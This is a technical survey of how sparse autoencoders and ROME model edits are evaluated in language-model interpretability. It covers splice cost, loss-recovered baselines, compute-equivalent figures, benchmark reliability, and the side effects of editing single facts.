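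Shrinkage does not fully explain the linear error. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 percent too short, which produces some error proportional to x. But if shrinkage were the only cause, Bx would point in nearly the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity close to one, and Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5.

They spliced SAEs into layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and added back either Bx or r to see how each part affects predictions. Adding back each part removed a share of the increase in loss from splicing that was roughly proportional to the part's size, though the linear part, Bx, perhaps removed slightly more than its share. So within a single SAE's reconstruction error, the size of a part was a fair guide to its effect on loss.

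A new SAE can learn more from the linear part of the error than from r. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on each part of the error from a single Gemma 2 9B SAE, where the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on r left 59 percent. The features learned from r were also about five percentage points less interpretable by an automated test. A better method of choosing the active features reduced the total error slightly but left r almost unchanged. Wider SAEs barely reduce r in the middle layers either, so if its effect on loss stays proportional to its size, splicing in an SAE will still increase the loss somewhat at any width.

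### Training on the model's predictions

Training an SAE on squared error does not favor the directions that matter for predictions. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues point out in *Features that Make a Difference* that training on activations alone neglects features with small activations that strongly influence the output. To correct this, they use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activation.

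A more direct remedy is to train the SAE on the predictions themselves. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, splice the SAE into the model during training, keep the model's own weights fixed, and minimize

KL + φ‖z‖₁

where the second term is the older penalty on feature strengths. They call these end-to-end SAEs. A second version also penalizes squared errors in all the layers after the splice, but still not at the splice itself.

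They trained SAEs with 46,080 features on layer 6 of GPT-2 small. For a close comparison they picked three with similar splice costs:

| Training target | Active features per token | Features in use | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL and errors in later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained on KL alone needed fewer than half as many active features as the ordinary one to reach the same loss. With equal numbers of active features, between 50 and 300, splicing in either end-to-end version raised the loss less than 45 percent as much as splicing in the ordinary SAE. The end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but ordinary SAEs did not noticeably improve with twice the data or a larger dictionary.

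An SAE trained only on predictions can lead the later layers to produce the right output through computations the original model doesn't use. Braun and colleagues found signs of this, as the activations in every later layer were much further from the original ones than with an ordinary SAE. The version that also penalizes errors in later layers mostly fixed the problem. Its errors in the last layers were about as small as the ordinary SAE's, and it kept most of the improvement in loss.

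Lee and Heimersheim also tested the features these SAEs learn by taking features that were not active in a passage and adding their directions to the activations at layer 6. Features from end-to-end SAEs changed the predictions no more than those from ordinary SAEs, and features from SAEs trained on KL alone changed them least. This surprised them because end-to-end training is supposed to find the directions that matter most for predictions. They suspect that the end-to-end features are spread more evenly over all directions, including ones that don't affect the model's predictions.

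Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the gain in loss doesn't require end-to-end training from the start. An SAE can train on squared error as usual and switch to a combined objective for the last 25 million tokens:

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

The factor α is the ratio of squared error to KL, recomputed for every batch so that the two terms have equal weight. A fixed factor would need tuning for each case, because the ratio ranged from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and the scaling of the activations. This short fine-tune reduced the performance loss from splicing by 20 to 50 percent.

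On Gemma-2-2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, the fine-tuned SAEs matched or beat SAEs trained fully end-to-end at 40, 80 and 160 active features, and took about half as long to train. With 20 active features, the fine-tuned SAE did worse and had not converged. At 160, an SAE trained on squared error alone did about as well as the end-to-end SAE.

Other small corrections also lowered the loss, such as training a low-rank linear map after the SAE or slightly adjusting the language model's weights. Adding the map after the fine-tune brought little extra benefit. Even a rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's own weights gave more than half of the full gain. Karvonen concluded that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple error that is easy to correct. Because such a small adjustment can remove a good part of the splice cost, that part may be weak evidence of whether the SAE has found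 the right features.

### Lower loss and results on other tasks

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to find out whether better sparsity and fidelity make an SAE more useful. Besides loss recovered, it includes these measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features suffice to classify texts by a labeled concept |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict where it fires |
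| Absorption | Whether a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one fires |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can alter one fact about an entity, such as Paris's country, and leave others alone |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few features stops a classifier from using an irrelevant cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the features for one class harms only that class's classifier |

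The eighth measure tests whether the SAE can remove dangerous biology knowledge from the model.

Absorption shows how an SAE can gain sparsity by learning worse features. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one feature for each concept needs both features active on a text about pigs. It needs only one if it instead learns a "pig" feature that includes the mammal direction and a "mammal except pig" feature. The reconstruction is the same and the sparsity score is better, but someone who uses the second feature to find texts about mammals will miss the ones about pigs.

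The Matryoshka SAE makes it harder to use fewer active features in this way. It contains nested dictionaries, and each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without the features outside it. If "mammal" is in a small dictionary and "pig" isn't, then "mammal" must fire on pigs too. This either adds an active feature or makes the reconstruction less accurate.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On 65,000-feature SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with fewer than 100 active features, the Matryoshka design ranked fifth of seven on loss recovered. But in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, it scored best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Widening the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 features improved loss recovered and worsened absorption for every design, though absorption worsened only slightly for Matryoshka.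 SCR fell for most of the other designs but generally rose for Matryoshka.

ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered but did best on single-feature probing when more than 200 features were active. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think the model may be too small to represent the tested concepts well.

Karvonen's KL fine-tune is a cleaner test because it lowers an existing SAE's loss without changing its design. ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR. TopK SAEs changed less, with gains on SCR and TPP and losses on RAVEL and unlearning. SAEs trained end to end from the start had about the same loss as the fine-tuned ones but clearly lower scores on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR. Training on KL requires passages in their natural order, whereas ordinary SAE training shuffles activations from many texts,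 and Karvonen suspects that this caused some of the lower scores. Karvonen also notes that end-to-end SAEs may represent the model's computation more faithfully, and that the real computation may be less tidy than the representations that score well on these tests.

### How reliable the task scores are

All of these comparisons depend on the task scores being good measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these scores, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin also co-authored SAEBench.

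The first test scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. If two SAEs are scored once each, their scores must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation between seeds for the difference to be reliable at the 95 percent level. The second test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them, added a few deliberately broken SAEs and a perfect one, and checked whether the task scores rose as the learned feature directions matched the true ones more closely.

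The number after SCR and TPP is the number of features deleted.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 | not testable |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | not testable |
| SCR, 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
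| TPP, 10 | 0.025 | about 0.04 | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

TPP with 10 deleted features is nearly useless for single comparisons, since the smallest reliable difference is larger than the typical score. SCR is worse because better SAEs tend to score lower when many features are deleted, and even with 10 deleted, the perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin deleted 500 features, both scores also fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

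The other scores have narrower defects. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE so that each feature used another feature's direction, sparse probing fell only from 0.858 to 0.857 and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, but RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The first two scores depend only on when features fire, so they can't detect a completely wrong reconstruction. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* also reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights get interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models.

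Most scores also failed to separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants from three random starts each, and only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of the seven were reconstruction measures, and the other three were two forms of the newer sparse probing and RAVEL's disentanglement score. None of the task scores separated the SAEs as cleanly as squared error did.

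These results weaken SAEBench's conclusion that better fidelity doesn't reliably improve task performance. Noise in a task score pulls its correlation with fidelity toward zero even if the two are closely related. Sparse probing would also miss some differences in fidelity because it doesn't use the decoder.

Noise alone probably doesn't explain the Matryoshka result, though. Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30 to 40 percent on SCR and absorption, and the SCR margin is well above the noise Chanin measured. But a high SCR score may not mean a better SAE. Karvonen and colleagues deleted 20 features, and in Chanin's artificial data the correlation between SCR and true quality changes from positive with 10 features deleted to negative with 50. Without SCR and TPP, the Matryoshka advantage depends on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption. Chanin did not audit absorption, and nobody can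 check RAVEL against known features. These results are still decent evidence that an SAE with worse fidelity can separate concepts better, but they come mainly from one model.

The KL fine-tune looks somewhat better after the audit. It lowered SCR for ReLU SAEs and raised SCR and TPP for TopK SAEs, but these changes are now weak evidence. On the other metrics, ReLU SAEs improved on sparse probing and RAVEL, while TopK SAEs got worse on RAVEL. Full end-to-end training still looks worse than its loss would lead us to expect, because those SAEs also scored lower on RAVEL and absorption.

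## Next-token loss in GPT-4: 98.2 percent recovered, 10 percent of the compute

When a splice raises loss by 0.1 or 0.2 nats, the increase is hard to judge on its own, so researchers often convert it into a percentage. The choice of conversion can make the same splice look nearly perfect or very damaging. In 2024 Gao and colleagues spliced an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. The splice scored 98.2 percent on loss recovered, which compares it with deleting the activation. But the spliced model's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

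Gao and colleagues put the 10 percent compute figure in their main text and the 98.2 percent recovered-loss figure in a footnote, because they considered compute the more natural measure. They trained the SAE on 40 billion tokens, using activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They also found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active features, which made GPT-4 a hard case.

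### How the baseline sets the score

Loss recovered takes three runs of the model on the same text: one with the original activations, one with the SAE's reconstructions, and one with the activations set to zero, which researchers call zero ablation. The score is

loss recovered = (L(zero) − L(spliced)) / (L(zero) − L(original))

An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0 percent, and a perfect one scores 100 percent. The same formula in terms of the splice cost ΔL is

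loss recovered = 1 − ΔL / (L(zero) − L(original))

For a given increase in loss from splicing in an SAE, the percentage recovered is higher when zero ablation raises the loss more. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats normally and 12.0 nats with the activations zeroed. An SAE that recovers 98 percent of that 10-nat gap leaves 0.2 nats, so the spliced model's loss is 2.2 nats.

A gap of 10 nats is realistic for the residual stream, because zeroing it deletes everything the earlier layers have computed. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) zeroed the stream at four layers of Gemma-7B. This raised the loss on their test text from 2.54 nats to between 12.5 and 30.4 nats, depending on the layer. A model that gave equal probability to each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a loss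 of ln 256,000, or 12.45 nats. At three of the four layers, then, an SAE gets credit for improving on a baseline that does worse than uniform guessing.

Zeroing the output of one attention layer or MLP usually does far less damage, because it leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. The next table shows three gated SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained at layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B, whose original loss was 1.970 nats. Gated SAEs determine which features are active separately from how strong they are.

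| Where the SAE is spliced in | Active features | Loss after zero ablation | Splice cost (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 77 | 2.005 | 0.003 | 90.6% |
| MLP output | 70 | 2.010 | 0.007 | 82.1% |
| Residual stream | 72 | 11.682 | 0.163 | 98.3% |

The residual-stream SAE has the best score but raises the loss by far the most. If the attention SAE had raised the loss by 0.163 nats, it would have scored about minus 370 percent. The residual-stream SAE had only a quarter as many features as the other two, but a residual-stream SAE as wide as those two, with 96 active features, still raised the loss by 0.134 nats. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that the raw rise in loss may be more informative for comparing different parts of a model.

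They also consider mean ablation a better baseline than zero ablation. Mean ablation replaces every activation with the average activation, so it removes what is specific to the text but keeps what all texts share. An SAE with almost no active features outputs little more than a constant. Its score falls toward zero when the baseline is mean ablation, but stays positive when the baseline is zero ablation, because it then gets credit for supplying the constant.

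If mean ablation gave a loss of 7.0 nats in the illustration above, the gap would be 5 nats and the same SAE would score 96 percent instead of 98. In general,

1 − (score with mean) = (1 − score with zero) × (L(zero) − L(original)) / (L(mean) − L(original))

The last factor depends only on the model, the text and where the SAE is spliced in. Changing the baseline therefore changes how close to perfect all SAEs at the same place look, but never their ranking, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues could compare gated SAEs with older ones using either baseline.

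### Converting the loss into training compute

The compute-equivalent cost compares the spliced model with other trained models instead of with a destroyed one. It requires a scaling law, which is a formula fitted to models of one family that gives the loss a training budget will buy. In a simple version, loss falls as a power of compute C:

L = a C^(−α)

If the original model used compute C and has loss L, and the spliced model has loss L′, then the compute C′ that would give L′ satisfies

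C′ / C = (L / L′)^(1/α)

With the illustrative losses of 2.0 and 2.2 and an assumed α of 0.05, the ratio is (2.0/2.2)^20, or about 15 percent. The other rows below use the same assumptions.

| Loss recovered | Loss of the spliced model (nats) | Equivalent share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2.01 | 91% |
| 99% | 2.10 | 38% |
| 98% | 2.20 | 15% |
| 95% | 2.50 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 3.00 | 0.03% |

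The two columns of percentages differ so much because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. With this exponent, doubling the compute lowers a loss of about 2 nats by only 0.07. The original model and the destroyed one are 10 nats apart, and all the models that anyone would want to use lie within a small part of that range, so their loss-recovered scores differ by only the top few percentage points.

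GPT-4's two figures are consistent in the same way. With an exponent of 0.05, a model with a tenth of the compute has a loss about 12 percent higher. If that rise is 1.8 percent of the gap between the original loss and the loss under zero ablation, the gap is nearly seven times the original loss. For an original loss of 2 nats, zero ablation would give a loss of roughly 15.6 nats, well within the range for Gemma-7B.

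Small errors in the fitted scaling law can change the reported compute figure by a factor of two. For the splice that recovers 98 percent, an exponent of 0.04 gives 9 percent of the compute, and an exponent of 0.06 gives 20 percent.

### The argument over which figure to report

Leo Gao had objected to zero ablation before the GPT-4 result came out, in a comment on Rajamanoharan and colleagues' announcement post, *Improving dictionary learning with gated sparse autoencoders* (2024). Gao asked why zero was the relevant baseline, since zero ablation completely destroyed the loss in Gao's own experiments. Gao guessed that GPT-2 would probably recover 90 percent of GPT-4's loss by this measure, with only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities. Gao suggested reporting the equivalent loss of compute instead.

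Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, agreed that zero ablation was "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. Nanda liked the idea of a compute figure but thought it would be hard to get the scaling laws precise enough. Nanda pointed out that the baseline made no difference to their paper, which only compared SAE designs with each other.

Another co-author defended zero ablation because it kept the results comparable with earlier work at Anthropic and was easier to explain than mean ablation, which requires a paper to specify the text used to compute the mean. This co-author's main objection to the compute figure was that calculating it requires information about smaller models as well as the SAE and the model itself. The co-author also objected that the figure doesn't transfer between parts of a model, since splicing an SAE into an attention layer barely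 affects the loss.

Gao replied that smaller models need little compute compared with the large one and that many model families already include them. Gao added that any measure based on reconstruction has the transfer problem, because different parts of a model carry information of different importance. The co-author then withdrew the second objection, because a compute figure could be rescaled against a baseline just as loss can.

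Gao seems right about what the number should mean, since a reader can interpret "10 percent of the compute" without knowing what happens when someone zeroes GPT-4's residual stream. But the practical objection still holds for anyone without a well-measured family of models, and a compute figure from a poorly fitted scaling law may look more precise than it is. Raw losses avoid both problems, and the revised gated SAE paper included them in full so that readers could scale them however they liked.

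Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, later argued that many people outside the field don't realize how much damage splicing does. Bushnaq estimated from scaling curves that splicing a single state-of-the-art SAE into one layer of the residual stream usually lowers a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Researchers who want to trace how features in different layers interact have to splice in several SAEs at once, which may do more damage.

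Part of Bushnaq's complaint applies to raw loss as well. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, although both are half a nat. With the exponent of 0.05 used above, the first rise is equivalent to keeping 0.3 percent of the compute, and the second to keeping 12 percent. Readers therefore need the original model's loss as well as ΔL.

Loss recovered is harder to interpret, because converting it back to a loss requires both the original loss and the baseline loss. Papers don't always give these, and Bushnaq found most papers' figures hard to convert. The best compute figure Bushnaq knew of was GPT-4's 10 percent, and Bushnaq guessed that most other SAEs were at 1 to 10 percent or worse. Most of those papers can't be checked, so the guess is weak evidence about any particular SAE. The residual-stream SAE for Pythia-2.8B in the table above does somewhat better, at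 about 20 percent, but only if its exponent is also 0.05.

### When reconstruction error predicts the loss

Gao and colleagues also checked whether reconstruction error could stand in for loss. They kept the number of active features fixed, varied only the SAE's width, and found a clean power law:

ΔL ≈ c × (reconstruction error)^β

KL divergence followed a power law too. Within such a series of SAEs, error is therefore a good proxy for splice cost.

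The curve changes with the design of the SAE. In GPT-2 small, with 128 active features, splicing in a TopK SAE raised the loss less than splicing in other designs with the same reconstruction error, so TopK's advantage over earlier designs was larger in loss than in error. In Yin and colleagues' results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, two SAEs both raise the loss by 0.016 nats, although one has twice the squared error of the other (0.468 against 0.229). These two SAEs differ in sparsity as well as design. The one with the larger error has 712 active features, and the other has 1,274.

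Changing the number of active features after training also breaks the relation between reconstruction error and loss. Gao and colleagues let trained TopK SAEs keep more features active than during training. Reconstruction error fell slightly at first and then became much worse, but the effect on loss was milder. Training on two sparsity levels at once largely fixed this, but made results at the original level slightly worse.

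### What papers report in 2025 and 2026

Loss recovered is still commonly defined with a zero baseline, as in *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), *Aligned Training* (2026) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026). *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses the average activation of each batch as the baseline, and also reports the raw increase in loss and the KL divergence.

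Mendoza-Smith's headline result is easy to misread. The paper introduces SAEs in which each feature's direction has only a few nonzero entries, which saves storage. For Qwen2.5-3B, one of these SAEs stores 293 times fewer decoder values than a standard SAE and keeps 84 percent of the standard SAE's loss-recovered score. That percentage is a reasonable way to compare two storage formats, but reading it as the share of the model's performance that is kept would be badly wrong. In the illustrative model above, even 84 percent of a perfect score means a loss of 3.6 nats, equivalent to less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute.

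Yin and colleagues report both the raw rise in loss and the percentage of loss recovered, and their results show how the percentage compresses differences near the top of its scale. In their main results, splicing in an SAE raises loss by 0.007 to 0.142 nats, while every SAE scores between 98.5 and 99.9 percent on loss recovered. On Gemma-2-2B, their method cut the rise for one SAE almost in half, from 0.031 to 0.016 nats, but the score increased only from 99.7 to 99.8 percent. The two measures can also rank SAEs from different models in opposite orders. An SAE for GPT-2 small raised loss by 0.142 nats and scored 98.6 percent, while one for Pythia-160M raised it by less, 0.114 nats, but scored 98.5 percent.

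Scores can also exceed 100 percent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues got such scores at the last attention layer of Gemma-7B, where even mean ablation lowered the loss. They attributed this to a difference between their text and Gemma's training text. *C2R* (2026) reports scores of 100 percent or more for most of the SAE designs it tests, along with a KL score. KL is more useful in such cases because it still measures how much the model's predictions changed.

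Compute-equivalent figures remain rare. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used GPT-4's 10 percent to illustrate how much splicing degrades performance. A newer figure comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire. Its method breaks a model's weights, rather than its activations, into many small components. The study uses a small model with four layers, 67 million parameters and a loss of 2.71 nats.

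The Goodfire researchers took their compute figure from the original model's training curve. A decomposed model scores 30 percent if its loss matches the original's after 30 percent of training. The score was 82 percent with all the regular components switched on, and fell to about 27 percent when the researchers randomly ablated components that should not matter for the current token. The lower figure is more relevant to interpretability, because an explanation that names a few components depends on the others being removable.

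This version needs only saved losses from training, not a family of models or a fitted scaling law, which removes much of the practical objection to Gao's proposal. But it probably gives a higher compute percentage. Training usually ends with a falling learning rate, which lowers the loss, and a model stopped partway through hasn't had that benefit. A separate model trained to completion could reach the same loss with less compute. The 27 percent and GPT-4's 10 percent are therefore not directly comparable, even apart from the differences in model size and method. Delisle and Tan don't convert their loss increases from splicing into compute, but they list each model's original loss beside them, so anyone with a suitable scaling law can do it.

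### What the average loss leaves out

Neither 98.2 percent nor 10 percent shows which of GPT-4's abilities the splice damaged, because loss is an average over tokens. A rise of 0.2 nats could mean 0.2 nats on every token, or 2 nats on one token in ten and no change on the rest. If the affected tokens were mostly steps in calculations, the model might lose its ability to do arithmetic and keep nearly all its other abilities.

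The "10 percent of the compute" figure describes how well the spliced GPT-4 predicts text, but it may not describe how the model behaves, because two models with the same average loss can have quite different strengths. A model trained with a tenth of the compute never learned some of what GPT-4 learned, whereas the spliced GPT-4 still has all its weights but lacks whatever the SAE failed to pass on at one layer.

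Another limitation is that Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages in all their experiments, which they acknowledge may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviors to appear. An SAE could lose information that matters only for following an argument over several pages, and next-token loss on such short passages would barely increase.

A small performance drop when an SAE is spliced into the model is also poor evidence that the SAE's features are meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values. The frozen versions did only modestly worse on loss and KL. Versions whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them.

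Gao and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model's performance remains when only the understood part of an SAE is used. They described each feature of their GPT-2 small SAEs by simple patterns of tokens, predicted from those patterns how strongly the feature would activate, and ran the model on the resulting reconstruction. The reconstruction explained more of GPT-2's performance than pairs of neighboring tokens could, and wider and sparser SAEs did better. For GPT-4, they reported that a large fraction of the feature activations they sampled did not yet have a single clear meaning.

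In the discussion of Bushnaq's argument, one participant asked whether anyone had compared a model's MMLU scores by subject with and without an SAE, and was told that a little of this work existed, but much less than there should be. Another, simpler suggestion was that researchers spend some time talking to the damaged model after splicing in an SAE, to find out what it has become worse at.

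## Editing facts with ROME: edit scores, perplexity and task accuracy

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) edited a single fact in GPT-2 XL, changing the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edit raised the model's perplexity from 68 to 6,275 and left it little better than guessing on a test of physical common sense. Yet the model's score for locality, the usual check for side effects, was perfect.

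Researchers who edit facts expect people to use the edited model, so they have often measured both perplexity and task accuracy on it. Researchers who splice in SAEs have rarely done this. The editing results mostly support using perplexity to detect severe damage, but some edited models have very high perplexity and nearly normal accuracy, and others have nearly normal perplexity and very low accuracy.

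### How ROME changes one fact

ROME edits one MLP, which has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the residual stream into a longer vector k, and the second, W, turns k into the output Wk. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* treats W as a key-value store, where k is a key that identifies a subject and Wk is the value that encodes facts about it.

Suppose someone wants to change the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. ROME takes four steps:

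1. Choose a layer. A method called causal tracing estimates which activations contributed most to the original answer. These are usually in middle layers, at the last token of the subject. The common default for GPT-2 XL is layer 17.
2. Compute the key. Run the model on "the United States" with several random pieces of text in front, and average the vectors at the subject's last token to get k.
3. Find the new value. Adjust the MLP's output at that token until the model completes the prompt with "Joe Biden", and call the adjusted output v.
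4. Change W so that it maps k to v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C is the sum of uuᵀ over the keys u that the layer computes on a large sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by k cancels the fraction and leaves W′k = v. For any other key u, the output becomes

W′u = Wu + s(v − Wk), with s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀu / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The edit therefore moves every output along the same direction, v − Wk, so the update has rank one. It moves the output for a key with s = 0.1 a tenth as far as the output for the edited key.

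Of the many matrices that map k to v, this formula gives the one that moves the outputs for the sampled keys least, as measured by tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ). Apart from a constant, this is the average squared displacement that Gupte and colleagues derived for weight changes in general. ROME therefore already minimizes editing's closest equivalent of reconstruction error, and finding out how the remaining displacement affects the model requires other measures.

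### What the edit scores measure

The most common test set, CounterFact, contains nearly 22,000 edits that replace a true fact with a false one. Papers usually report three scores:

- Efficacy, or reliability, is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
- Generalization is the same share on paraphrases of the prompt.
- Locality, also called specificity, is the share of prompts about other subjects on which the answer stays the same.

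In CounterFact, the locality prompts are about other subjects that had the same answer as the edited subject before the edit. If an edit changes one professor's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a locality prompt is about where another professor at the Illinois institute works. The model passes if it still gives the Illinois institute a higher probability than the Massachusetts one.

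Locality became the usual measure of damage because it tests for a known failure, in which an edit also changes the answers to neighboring prompts. In ROME's original tests, ordinary fine-tuning reached 100 percent efficacy on GPT-J but gave wrong answers to nearly 90 percent of the neighboring prompts. Measuring locality also takes little compute, since the model only has to score a few short answers.

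But the test is easy to pass. The correct answer can lose most of its probability, and the model still passes if the edit's new answer remains less likely. A model that ranked the two answers at random would pass about half the time, and would also score about 50 percent on efficacy.

Other versions of locality compare the model's answers with an answer key. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an unedited Llama 3 8B with 2,000 questions from ZsRE, another common test set. The model's answers agreed with the key on only 33 percent of the questions. Even among those, every token of the listed answer was the model's first choice in only 0.5 percent of cases, because the model usually worded its answer differently.

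A more lenient accuracy test supplies the earlier tokens of the listed answer and checks whether the model predicts the next one. Accuracy on this test was 40.6 percent when the model knew the answer and 37.6 percent when it didn't, so the test mostly measures how predictable the wording is. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the edited model with the original instead, for example by KL divergence at the end of each question.

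Teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens, also inflates efficacy scores. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that every editing method it tested scored lower when the model wrote the whole answer itself, because early mistakes then affected later tokens.

### Single edits that destroy a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7b one fact at a time, starting from the original model each time. They measured perplexity on 50 sentences and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. With ROME, 77 CounterFact edits collapsed GPT-2 XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama2-7b. Fewer than four edits in a thousand collapsed each model, too few to noticeably change average scores.

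For each model, the edited version with the highest perplexity was then tested on PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. The model has to choose the sensible way to do an everyday task in PIQA, choose the best continuation of a text in HellaSwag, and predict the last word of a passage in LAMBADA.

| Model | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8% → 52.7% | 40.0% → 25.7% | 44.6% → 0% |
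| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4% → 51.9% | 49.5% → 26.2% | 61.4% → 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5% → 50.9% | 57.1% → 26.1% | 68.1% → 0.1% |
| Guessing | | 50% | 25% | 0% |

GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose by a factor of 2,600, which is a 7.9-nat increase in loss, whereas the SAE splices in earlier sections mostly increased loss by 0.1 to 0.2 nats. A model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of only about 50,000.

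The scores meant to detect side effects did badly. Yang, Sun and colleagues compared the Motion edit with one that changed the location of Vanderbilt University's headquarters from Nashville to Toronto. They computed locality, consistency (the similarity between generated text and reference texts) and fluency (which is higher when the generated text is less repetitive).

| Measure | Motion edit | Vanderbilt edit |
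|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (unedited: 68.39) | 6,275 | 68.38 |
| PIQA (unedited: 70.8%) | 54.6% | 70.8% |
| Locality | 1 | 0 |
| Consistency | 69.1 | 43.7 |
| Fluency | 612 | 643 |

The collapsed model scored better on locality and consistency, and the two models scored nearly the same on fluency. Yang, Sun and colleagues say locality failed to reveal the collapse because it uses a small number of questions and a simple task, which only requires completing a few tokens.

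### Perplexity as a stand-in for task accuracy

Running benchmarks after every edit would take too much compute, so Yang, Sun and colleagues tested whether perplexity could replace them. They collected 10,000 sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages, and used 1,000 of them for this test. They produced 23 edited versions of each of the three models. Twenty had perplexities spread as evenly as possible between the original model's perplexity and 1,000, and the other three had perplexities near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000.

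The researchers used any editing method that produced the desired perplexity, since the choice of method didn't matter for this purpose. A single ROME edit brought Llama2-7b to a perplexity of 9,613, and 18 rounds of fine-tuning brought another copy to 97. They tested all the models on PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. They also tested Llama2-7b on part of MMLU and two question-answering datasets, Natural Questions and SQuAD2.0.

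Accuracy fell as perplexity rose on every task, and every rank correlation was significant at the 1 percent level. The correlation was weaker on the two question-answering tests because accuracy dropped to chance level early and could not fall further.

This is good evidence that perplexity detects a collapse, which is all that Yang, Sun and colleagues recommend it for, but much weaker evidence that it detects small drops in capability. The Llama2-7b models are at 20 perplexity levels between 37 and 1,000, about 50 points apart, so the second one already has more than twice the original perplexity. A cutoff of 1,000 would also be far too loose a limit on lost capability, since it allows GPT-2 XL's cross-entropy loss to rise by 2.7 nats.

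A moderate rise in perplexity can affect tasks very unevenly. Yang, Sun and colleagues made 107 ordinary edits in a row to Llama2-7b with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads many edits over several layers. Perplexity rose from 37 to 100. The model's score fell from 78.5 to 70.7 percent on PIQA, a test of common sense, and from 18.6 to 1.2 percent on Natural Questions, a test of factual question answering. Nobody could have predicted this difference from perplexity alone.

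Average perplexity over many edited models is even harder to interpret. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's mean perplexity from 17.80 to 44.51. Most edits may have done moderate damage, or a few may have made the model collapse. If four edited models in a thousand had a perplexity near 6,700 and the rest were unchanged, the mean would rise by about 27.

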